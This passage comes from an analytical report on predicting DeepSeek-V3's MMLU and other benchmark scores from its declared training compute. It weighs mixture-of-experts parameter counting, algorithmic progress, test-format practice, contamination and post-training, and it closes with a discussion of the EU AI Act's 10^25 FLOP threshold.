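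leverage = (A + 0.0163)^x, where x = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²

In this formula, G is twice the model's internal width divided by the expert's width. DeepSeek-V3 has an activation ratio of 9/257, or 3.5%, and a G of 7. At its training compute, x is −0.83 and the leverage is about 12, which gives a dense-equivalent size of 440 billion parameters.

Much of that figure comes from the compute term, which makes the gain grow with the training budget. The largest experiments behind the formula used 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3's training run used 11,000 times as much. If the gain stopped growing beyond 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the leverage would be 4.8 and the equivalent size would be 176 billion parameters, not far from the geometric mean.

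Ling-mini-beta provides some evidence that leverage grows with compute. The researchers trained it and the dense 6.1B model on the same trillion tokens, and their final losses differed by only about 0.01. Across a large set of benchmarks, Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 points and the dense model 44.0, even though the dense model used about seven times as much compute. At Ling-mini-beta's budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicts a leverage of 6.5. If leverage stopped growing at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the prediction would be 4.9. This is a single pair of models, though, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than 600 times as much compute as Ling-mini-beta.

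In theory, adding experts could change a scaling law's constants or its exponents. A change in the constants would make compute more effective by the same factor at every scale, while a better exponent would make that factor grow with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) addresses when adding experts mainly affects the constants. If this is usually the case for large models, the leverage of 12 is too high.

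Recent papers don't agree on one scaling law. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, uses 446 experiments to derive a law with five factors: data, total size, active size, the number of active experts and the share of experts that every token uses. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that studies reach different conclusions and agree mainly that total size, active size or both matter most.

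The next table shows how the usable estimates change the MMLU residual.

| Basis of the estimate | Dense-equivalent size | Multiple of active count | Residual, Llama 3.1 | Residual, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues (midpoint) | 58 billion | 1.6 | +8.8 | +4.3 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 90 billion | 2.4 | +6.9 | +1.8 |
| Geometric mean | 158 billion | 4.3 | +5.0 | −1.0 |
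| Tian and colleagues, gain as at 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 176 billion | 4.8 | +4.6 | −1.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, gain growing with compute | 440 billion | 12 | +1.8 | −4.8 |

The geometric mean falls in the middle of the range, so it is a reasonable central guess, but that doesn't confirm it. DeepSeek-V3 scores above the Llama 3.1 curve's prediction under every estimate. Sparsity explains between a fifth and five-sixths of that gap.

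A single equivalent size can't suit every benchmark, either. *Parameters vs FLOPs* found that models with the same loss usually had the same scores whatever their sparsity, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. It suggests this is because they do less arithmetic on each token. DeepSeek-V3 shows a similar weakness, scoring 5.5 points below Llama 3.1 405B on RACE-High. Ling-mini-beta, however, beat its dense counterpart on that test by 2.6 points. It was clearly weaker on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, scoring 35.7% against the dense model's 48.0%.

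### DeepSeek-V2 as a second case

A count that works for DeepSeek-V3 should also work for DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion total parameters and scored 78.4% on MMLU.

| Count for DeepSeek-V2 | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Llama 3.1: prediction (residual) | Llama 2: prediction (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 21 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 69.0% (+9.4) | 70.7% (+7.7) |
| Geometric mean | 70 billion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 76.1% (+2.3) | 80.1% (−1.7) |
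| Total | 236 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 81.4% (−3.0) | 87.1% (−8.7) |

Counting total parameters almost removed DeepSeek-V3's residual on the Llama 3.1 curve, but it puts DeepSeek-V2 below both curves. The geometric mean fits DeepSeek-V2 better, leaving a small positive residual on one curve and a small negative one on the other. To match DeepSeek-V2's score exactly, the equivalent size would need to be about 108 billion parameters on the Llama 3.1 curve and 55 billion on the Llama 2 curve.

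Comparing the two DeepSeek models also helps to separate sparsity from other improvements. On the Llama 3.1 curve, DeepSeek-V3 exceeds its prediction by about 0.25 logits more than DeepSeek-V2 does. This difference is almost the same under all three counts, so the choice of count can't explain it. On the Llama 2 curve, the difference is 0.12 logits under the active count and close to zero under the other two. The evidence for a further improvement therefore depends on how much one trusts the flatter Llama 3.1 curve.

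### Why a reference set needs one rule throughout

When a reference set contains mixture-of-experts models, the forecaster has to count their parameters in the same way as those of the model being predicted. Suppose a forecaster starts from DeepSeek-V2's score and extrapolates using the slope of the nine-model fit, 0.631 logits per tenfold increase in compute. The way parameters are counted determines how much more compute DeepSeek-V3 appears to have used than DeepSeek-V2.

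| Count for DeepSeek-V2 | Count for DeepSeek-V3 | Apparent increase in compute | Predicted MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 3.2 times | 83.3% |
| Geometric mean | Geometric mean | 4.1 times | 84.2% |
| Total | Total | 5.2 times | 85.1% |
| Active | Total | 58 times | 91.7% |
| Total | Active | 0.29 times | 72.0% |

The predictions that use the same kind of parameter count throughout are within 2 points of each other, while those that mix counts are almost 20 points apart. It is easy to mix the counts when using a table compiled from several sources, because its "parameters" column may list total counts for some models and active counts for others.

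The consistent predictions agree because the two models have similar architectures. The ratio of total to active parameters is 11 in DeepSeek-V2 and 18 in DeepSeek-V3, so most of the correction cancels. The correction doesn't cancel when the reference models are dense, and it grows as models become sparser. *MoE Model Sparsity*, a chart of published models, shows the ratio of active to total parameters falling over time.

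### Which count to use

The active parameter count is the right one for calculating training compute. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs*, an estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token stays close to an itemised count of the arithmetic at every level of sparsity tested.

SemiAnalysis' *Active parameters* and *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) both note that the total parameter count is the right one for memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight H100 chips. Llama 3.1 405B would fit, even though it needs 11 times as much arithmetic per token.

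The cost of running a model can depend on both its active and total parameter counts. Epoch AI explains that arithmetic dominates when a server processes many tokens at once, so cost follows the active count. When a server must generate text quickly for few users, reading the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and the total count matters more. Epoch AI's dense-equivalent formula for this fast case gives about 220 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3. This number describes serving speed and has no bearing on test scores, although it is similar to some of the estimates above.

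Neither the active nor the total parameter count is adequate for predicting performance. The active count leaves out capacity that is known to lower loss, and the total count treats an expert used for one token in 32 as equal to a parameter used for every token. It is safest to predict from an earlier mixture-of-experts model of similar design. If only dense models are available, a range of equivalent sizes reflects the uncertainty better than a single size. For DeepSeek-V3, a range of 90 to 440 billion equivalent parameters would give an MMLU prediction of 80–85% from Llama 3.1 and 85–92% from Llama 2.

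A forecaster in December 2024 would have had only two of the five studies with usable formulas, because the other three appeared in 2025. Those two suggested gains of about 1.6 times and nearly 40 times, a range too wide to be much help.

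## What could explain the gap

The Llama 2 curve reaches DeepSeek-V3's MMLU score at 3.5 times DeepSeek-V3's training compute, and the Llama 3.1 curve reaches it at 23 times. General progress in training methods, better training data, training on test-like questions and DeepSeek's own design changes could each account for part of this gap. Post-training also matters, but only for the chat model.

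These causes overlap. A developer that picks training text by checking which text raises benchmark scores is improving its data, preparing the model for tests and contributing to general progress at once. Each estimate is therefore for what one cause could explain acting alone, and adding the estimates would count some improvements more than once.

### Progress in training methods

Developers keep finding ways to reach a lower loss with the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the speed of this progress from over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. (Ho later led the Rosetta Stone study of benchmark scores as well.) They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let parameters and data become more effective every year:

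N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b and doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years. Their preferred fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months.

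Llama 2 came out 17 months before DeepSeek-V3, so the trend predicts a gain of 2^(17/8.4), or 4.1 times, with a range from 2.3 to 14. This is close to the 3.5 times found on the Llama 2 curve. But Llama 3.1 came out only five months before DeepSeek-V3, so the predicted gain is 1.5 times (1.3 to 2.2), far below the 23 times found on the Llama 3.1 curve. Allowing for the trend would change the residual on the Llama 2 curve from 7.2 points to −0.8, but it would only cut the residual on the Llama 3.1 curve from 11.2 points to 9.0.

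The match with Llama 2 is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama 3.1 appeared a year after Llama 2, so on the same trend it should have needed about 2.7 times less compute for a given score. But Llama 3.1 70B and 405B used 2.1 and 4.9 times as much compute as the Llama 2 curve implies for their scores. Because the trend fails badly for these models, which came out between Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, its success with DeepSeek-V3 may be a coincidence.

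Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't give reliable results over short periods, and five months is very short. They measured loss on Wikipedia articles and news text, not exam scores. Their estimate leaves out post-training and can't separate better algorithms from better data.

#### What the trend consists of

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the trend to particular innovations. They trained small models with and without each innovation and measured how much compute it saved. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. They then compared Transformers, the type of network used in all the models discussed here, with LSTMs, an older type that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as Transformers to reach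 a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Extrapolating these results to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times per year. The trend of Ho and colleagues implies a gain of 22,000 times, or about 2.8 times per year. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that the larger figure may be too high by about a factor of ten, because bigger models tended to use newer methods, which makes the effects of size and method hard to separate. That correction would bring the two yearly rates close together.

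Their breakdown matters more for DeepSeek-V3 than their rate does. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the extrapolated gain comes from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Meta already had both improvements when it trained Llama 2, so most of the historical trend can't explain the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and its reference models.

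The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The series appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as dense Transformers, showing no progress. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual model, which multiplies compute by a single efficiency factor, misspecified. A trend over time can indicate how unusual DeepSeek-V3 was for its date, but it doesn't identify a cause.

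### The dispute over whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

The best-known argument that DeepSeek-V3 was unexceptional comes from Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend US restrictions on chip exports to China.

Amodei guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold per year, counting improvements in both hardware and algorithms. A new model should then cost a quarter to a third as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, a difference Amodei estimates as a factor of two in compute. Together the two factors come to about eight, so DeepSeek-V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and DeepSeek's declared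 cost was $5.6 million. If Anthropic spent between $20 million and $50 million, the ratio is between 4 and 9, which fits Amodei's conclusion that DeepSeek-V3 was "on-trend at best".

The calculation slightly overstates the trend's effect. The essay describes the American models as seven to ten months older than DeepSeek-V3, and at fourfold per year that gap gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, not 3 to 4. The expected ratio would then be about 4.5 to 6.3, in the middle of the plausible range for the actual ratio. The factor of two for quality is only a judgement, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic spent. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei repeated the fourfold figure but qualified it with "roughly that, give or take".

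Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed reply. Commenters on a LessWrong copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, questioned other parts of it, such as how little attention it paid to one of DeepSeek's reasoning models. The opposing view appears mainly in reactions to the model's release from Karpathy and Interconnects, which both treated its efficiency as remarkable. Open models with known compute allow a direct comparison.

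| Reference set | Months before DeepSeek-V3 | Gain needed | Expected at 2.1 times per year (Gundlach and colleagues) | Expected with halving every 8.4 months (Ho and colleagues) | Expected at 4 times per year (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Nine models from six developers | 14 (average) | 13 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 23 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
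| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 is on trend relative to Llama 2 and ahead of the trend relative to the other three sets. Even the fastest estimate from the Rosetta Stone study, a twentyfold gain per year, would give only a 3.5-fold gain over the five months since Llama 3.1.

Both sides could be right, because they compare DeepSeek-V3 with different models. If Anthropic and OpenAI were already training more efficiently than Meta, DeepSeek-V3 was exceptional compared with Meta's models but not with theirs. Qwen2.5 fits this explanation, since it also scored well above the Llama 3.1 curve. A forecaster would still have been surprised, because the companies with the more efficient models hadn't published their compute.

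### Training data and practice for the test

Two models with the same training compute can score differently because one was trained more on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. For example, a model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams has learned to use information from the rest of its training to pick a letter from A to D. Contamination means that the training data included the actual test questions, perhaps with their answers, so the model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. The researchers regard contamination as a fault, but training on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

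They studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report adding instructions and question-answer text to their pretraining data. For each benchmark the researchers fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise, r is the guessing score, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The value of θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren.

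The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar questions.

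Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible ending to a short description of an everyday scene, and evaluators usually compare the probabilities a model gives to the full text of each ending. Newer models had no lead in this format, but they led by 11 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the lead nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options.

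#### How much practice could explain for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 wasn't in the sample, but the 7-point lead on MMLU is almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's 7.2-point residual on the Llama 2 curve. The lead would explain only part of that residual, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. A 7-point rise from 55% to 62%, in the middle of the range the researchers studied, is 0.29 logits. Adding that to the Llama 2 prediction gives 84.1%, which would explain about 4 of the 7.2 points.

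The argument is weaker for Llama 3.1. Meta chose the Llama 3 data mixture partly by testing its effect on benchmarks, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count Llama 3 among the newer models. Training on the test task can explain DeepSeek-V3's residual on the Llama 3.1 curve only if DeepSeek-V3 had more of it than Meta's models did.

Changes in the training data may explain part of the gap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that mathematics and programming made up a larger share of the training data than they had for DeepSeek-V2. On AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams in English and Chinese, the DeepSeek-V3 base model scored 79.6%, up from 57.5% for DeepSeek-V2. Qwen2.5 72B scored 75.8%, but Llama 3.1 405B scored only 60.6% despite using far more compute. The Chinese questions put Llama at a disadvantage, but they can't explain a 22-point rise between two DeepSeek models that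 were both trained heavily on Chinese text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, states that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. But some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the paper acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Such pages would provide practice at answering questions as well as knowledge. Other companies that collected web text in 2024 presumably picked up similar pages, so it's unclear whether this gave DeepSeek an advantage.

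Practice on exams can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 also did well where such practice should help little. It scored 88.9% on HellaSwag, which DeepSeek graded by comparing probabilities, compared with 89.2% for Llama 3.1 405B and 84.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. Its loss on the Pile was only 1% higher than the Llama model's. If loss falls with compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found, Meta's recipe would have needed about nine times DeepSeek-V3's compute to reach that loss. This rough figure suggests that most of the advantage over Llama 3.1 was real efficiency.

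Better data could also have raised that efficiency, by letting the model learn more per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better datasets gave at most about a threefold gain, but call this highly uncertain. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of the newest one claimed a tenfold gain. DeepSeek hasn't released its data, so nobody outside the company can train another model on it and measure the difference.

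#### Contamination

*DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek took steps against contamination in the pretraining data, but such steps are rarely complete. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI agents, summarises earlier findings that text-matching filters miss paraphrased questions. Test material can also reach a model through datasets derived from the benchmark.

METR tested DeepSeek-V3 with paraphrased and unpublished questions and found no sign of memorisation, but it tested only the chat model and only on GPQA. DeepSeek also tested chat models on LiveCodeBench programming tasks from August to November 2024, which had little time to spread across the web. When allowed to reason first, DeepSeek-V3 solved 40.5% of them, compared with 31.1% for Qwen2.5 72B and 28.4% for Llama 3.1 405B. Its lead on programming therefore doesn't depend on old, widely copied questions. MMLU has been public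 since 2020, and there appears to be no similar test of DeepSeek-V3 on it, so contamination could still have added to the score behind the main residual.

### Post-training

In March 2025 DeepSeek released an update called DeepSeek-V3-0324. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324*, a catalogue page that quotes DeepSeek's figures, lists these changes:

| Chat model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
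|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 59.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.4% | 68.4% | 81.2% |
| Change in points | +19.8 | +9.3 | +5.3 |

The technical report gives the original model's AIME score as 39.2%, a trivial difference. The Decoder reports that the update scored 55% on the Aider Polyglot coding benchmark in an independent test, up from the 49.6% that DeepSeek reported for the original.

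The comparison is useful because the two versions seem to share a base model. *Model Overview*, a page on an unofficial website, describes the update as keeping the same base architecture and attributes the improvement to post-training methods inspired by DeepSeek-R1. However, an unchanged architecture doesn't rule out some extra pretraining.

If post-training accounts for the whole improvement, it added 9.3 points on GPQA Diamond in three months. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, getting the same improvement from pretraining would take about six times the compute. The original chat model's residual against Qwen2.5 on that benchmark was 9.8 points, so better post-training could plausibly produce all of it. A forecast based on pretraining compute would be the same for both versions.

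#### How outputs from R1 entered the chat model

The chat model learned partly from the outputs of the R1-series model, a technique called distillation. R1's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't simply copy them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the process in four steps.

1. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or programming. Some of its examples paired a problem with an ordinary answer, and others paired it with R1's answer and an instruction to reflect on and check the work.
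2. Reinforcement learning then taught the specialist to use R1's habits of checking even without that instruction.
3. The specialist generated many answers, and DeepSeek kept only the good ones.
4. These answers became part of the 1.5 million examples used to fine-tune the DeepSeek-V3 base model.

DeepSeek measured the effect on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Adding the distilled examples raised its MATH-500 score from 74.6% to 83.2% and its LiveCodeBench score from 31.1% to 37.4%. The average length of its MATH-500 answers nearly doubled, from 769 to 1,510 tokens, so part of the gain came from writing longer answers.

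The rise on MATH-500 is 0.52 logits. If distillation helped DeepSeek-V3 by the same amount, the chat model would have scored 84.5% without it instead of 90.2%. Its residual on MATH would then fall from 7.3 points to 1.6 against Qwen2.5, but only from 26.8 to 21.1 against Llama 3.1.

None of this can explain the base model's scores, which come from the model before DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's examples. AI-written text could have affected those scores only through the pretraining data, such as the web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models.

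### DeepSeek's technical changes

Many of the engineering advances that reports often credit for DeepSeek-V3's efficiency can't explain the gap between its predicted and actual scores, because they reduced the cost or time of each operation without improving what the model learned from it. Those savings don't affect a prediction based on FLOP.

| Change | New since DeepSeek-V2? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
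| Many small experts | No | Higher scores per FLOP |
| More mathematics and code in the data | Yes | Probably higher scores per FLOP in those subjects |
| Load balancing without a penalty | Yes | Slightly higher scores per FLOP |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes | Higher scores on some tests, faster text generation |
| Multi-head latent attention | No | Less memory needed to generate text |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Yes | Faster and cheaper operations |
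| Overlapping communication with calculation | Yes | Less time spent waiting for data |

Amodei likewise describes DeepSeek's innovations as mostly about engineering efficiency, and singles out two. One was pushing the mixture-of-experts design further than before, which raises performance per FLOP. The other concerned the key-value cache, the data about earlier tokens that a model stores while generating text. Multi-head latent attention compresses this cache, and DeepSeek describes the resulting performance as comparable to that of ordinary attention, so the compression mainly makes the model more efficient to run.

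Sparsity is the largest technical cause supported by controlled evidence, though estimates of its effect range from 1.6 to 12 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of two, near the low end of that range, for mixture-of-experts models in general.

The gain from load balancing is much smaller. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts, which wastes the others. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but the penalty then competes with the goal of predicting text well. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias that affects only whether the router chooses it. After each training step, the bias goes down for overloaded experts and up for the rest. (DeepSeek kept a very small penalty for extreme cases.)

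DeepSeek tested this method and multi-token prediction separately, on models with about 229 billion total parameters, each trained on over 500 billion tokens. The two models in each test differed only in whether they used the method.

| | Penalty | No penalty | Without multi-token prediction | With multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
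| MMLU | 68.3% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 66.6% |
| MATH | 37.2% | 39.6% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 46.3% | 44.5% | 53.7% |

By Kaplan and colleagues' slope, removing the penalty lowers the loss as much as about 13% more compute would. Multi-token prediction lowers it as much as about 3% more compute would, which is roughly the compute needed to train the extra layer. Both changes improved programming scores, but HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so chance could account for much of the difference. Both lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

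These results narrow down why DeepSeek-V3 beat DeepSeek-V2 by more than its extra compute would suggest. V2 already had small experts and latent attention, and V3's two new learning methods don't seem to help on MMLU at this scale. That leaves somewhat greater sparsity and better data as possible causes. Better data seems more likely to explain most of the additional gain, especially given the jump on AGIEval, but DeepSeek hasn't published an experiment that isolates its effect.

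### How the causes combine

The causes overlap by a measurable amount. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from their separate experiments and got a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all the changes together gained only 7.9-fold.

The next table converts four of the causes into points on MMLU. Each row assumes that nothing else changed.

| Cause acting alone | Assumed gain | Part of the 7.2 points on Llama 2 | Part of the 11.2 points on Llama 3.1 |
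|---|---|---|---|
| General progress, halving every 8.4 months | 4.1 and 1.5 times | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Sparsity, by the geometric-mean rule | 4.3 times | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Better data, upper estimate | 3 times | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Practice on the test format | 0.29 logits | 4.2 | Unknown |

The Llama 2 column adds up to 27 points, almost four times the 7.2-point residual it is meant to explain. The explanations overlap, since general progress already includes better data and new architectures, and data chosen to raise exam scores also gives the model practice at exams. Several combinations would account for the residual, and the benchmark scores aren't enough to tell which is right.

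The 11.2-point Llama 3.1 residual is harder to explain. Sparsity and better data are distinct enough to combine, and multiplying their gains gives a factor of 13, which would leave 1.6 points unexplained. If they overlapped as much as the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined gain would be a factor of about 5.6, leaving 4.1 points. More training on exam-style questions than Meta's models had could explain the rest, and so could errors in a curve drawn through only three models.

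## What the gap means for estimating a model from declared compute

Suppose that at the end of December 2024 an inspector has to estimate the MMLU score of DeepSeek-V3's base model, and how far off that estimate could be, without running the model. The inspector knows the model's training compute (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP), architecture and release date, and can compare it with the nine models from six developers used in the pooled fit.

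### What each fact adds

Without any of the three facts, the inspector can only average the nine earlier scores, which gives 70.4% when the averaging is done on their logits. Their spread gives a 90% range of 50% to 85%, which should contain the scores of nine out of ten new models if they resemble the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3's measured score of 87.1% is above that range.

Knowing the compute raises the estimate to 77.1% and narrows the range to 62–87.3%. The measured score is just below the upper end. The range also includes the scores of Llama 2 70B (68.9%) and Llama 3.1 405B (85.2%), so the inspector couldn't tell whether the new model was closer to Meta's best model of July 2023 or its best of July 2024.

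The architecture helps because it can be used to calculate a dense-equivalent size. Using the size given by the geometric-mean rule raises the estimate to 83.3%. But that size could be anywhere from 90 to 440 billion parameters, and a range of estimates that covers both ends runs from 66% to 95%.

To use the release date, we can refit the nine models with an extra term:

logit(score) = 0.880 + 0.473 (log₁₀C − 24) + 0.043m

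where m is the number of months after October 2023, the nine models' average release date. For DeepSeek-V3, m is 14 and the estimate is 84.9%.

| Facts used | Estimate | 90% range | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 50–85% | +16.7 |
| Compute | 77.1% | 62–87% | +10.0 |
| Compute and architecture | 83.3% | 66–95% | +3.8 |
| Compute and release date | 84.9% | 69–93% | +2.2 |
| All three | 88.3% | 73–96% | −1.2 |

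The extra facts improve the estimate a lot but barely narrow the range. An inspector who used compute alone would have needed a margin of at least 10 points to be right. With all three facts, a margin of 2 points would have been enough, but the nine models would not have justified quoting one that small.

### Why low estimates are the costly ones

If the estimate is too high, someone spends time testing a harmless model, but if it is too low, a capable model may reach the public with no outside tests. DeepSeek let anyone download DeepSeek-V3, so nobody could have recalled it.

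Large errors also seem to be underestimates more often than overestimates. A curve fitted to older models reflects how developers trained them, while newer models benefit from what developers have learned since. Seven models with known compute, released after the newest of the nine and before DeepSeek-V3, provide a small test. They are DeepSeek-V2, the three Llama 3.1 models and the three largest Qwen2.5 models. The compute-only fit is 5 to 8 points too low for DeepSeek-V2 and the Qwen2.5 models, and 1 to 2 points too high for the Llama models.

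### Two ways to correct the estimate

The date term cuts the average error on those seven models from 4.3 points to 3.0. It nearly removes the errors for Qwen2.5 but overestimates Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points.

The accuracy of the regression with a monthly term for DeepSeek-V3 is partly luck. The 90% range for the monthly coefficient runs from −0.009 to 0.094, so the data from nine models don't show that scores rise with time at fixed compute. Taken literally, the coefficient implies that efficiency grows twelvefold every year, three times Amodei's guess. Leaving out MPT-30B lowers the prediction for DeepSeek-V3 to 82.9%, and leaving out Llama 65B raises it to 87.2%. The inspector could instead use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. That gives 82.2%, but it counts some progress twice because the pooled slope already includes some.

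The other remedy is to use only the most efficient recent models, here DeepSeek-V2 and the three Qwen2.5 models, which all lie between 0.37 and 0.40 logits above the pooled fit. Adding their average lead of 0.38 logits to the pooled fit gives 83.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the same as Qwen2.5's own curve. This correction is better supported because models from two companies agree so closely, but it still leaves a residual of 4.0 points.

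This correction can't remove the residual entirely, since a curve drawn through the best models so far will be too low for any model that beats them. Some of those models may also score well because they were trained on questions similar to the test's. The correction would overestimate the scores of the three Llama 3.1 models by 5 to 10 points, but for an inspector deciding which models to test, overestimates are less harmful than underestimates.

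Both remedies depend on knowing the training compute of recent models, which a regulator could find out more easily than the public. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and show it to the authorities on request.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the EU's threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

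Counting only the operations performed, DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that amount. Counting all its parameters would give six times that amount, so the legal result depends on the counting rule. The European Commission (2025) explains how to count in its guidelines for providers, but gives no explicit rule for mixture-of-experts models. The guidelines apply the familiar formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with all parameters counted, only to "some dense" language models. Their general method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations performed in each. An expert performs no operations for tokens that aren't routed to it, so only active parameters count. Erben and colleagues say this explicitly in a study for the Commission's research centre, though the study doesn't necessarily represent the Commission's view.

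The other counting rules make little difference to DeepSeek-V3:

- An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and recomputation to save memory doesn't count. The fuller figure of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with attention and multi-token prediction, is therefore the right starting point.
- Generating private synthetic data counts, including any discarded answers. Suppose DeepSeek generated 100 answers of 10,000 tokens for each of its 1.5 million fine-tuning examples (both numbers are invented, and generous). At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, that adds 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
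- Training a model whose outputs then teach another doesn't count, so the training of the R1-series model that helped DeepSeek-V3 drops out.
- Later development by the same provider belongs to the same model. On that reading, the 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP that turned the DeepSeek-V3 base model into DeepSeek-R1 would count as well.

The total is about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold. The 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow wouldn't bring it over.

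The Act therefore presumes high-impact capabilities for Llama 3.1 405B but not for DeepSeek-V3, which scored about as well. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists it as in force. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the changes described in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and no new compute threshold. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

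#### Forecasts as legal evidence

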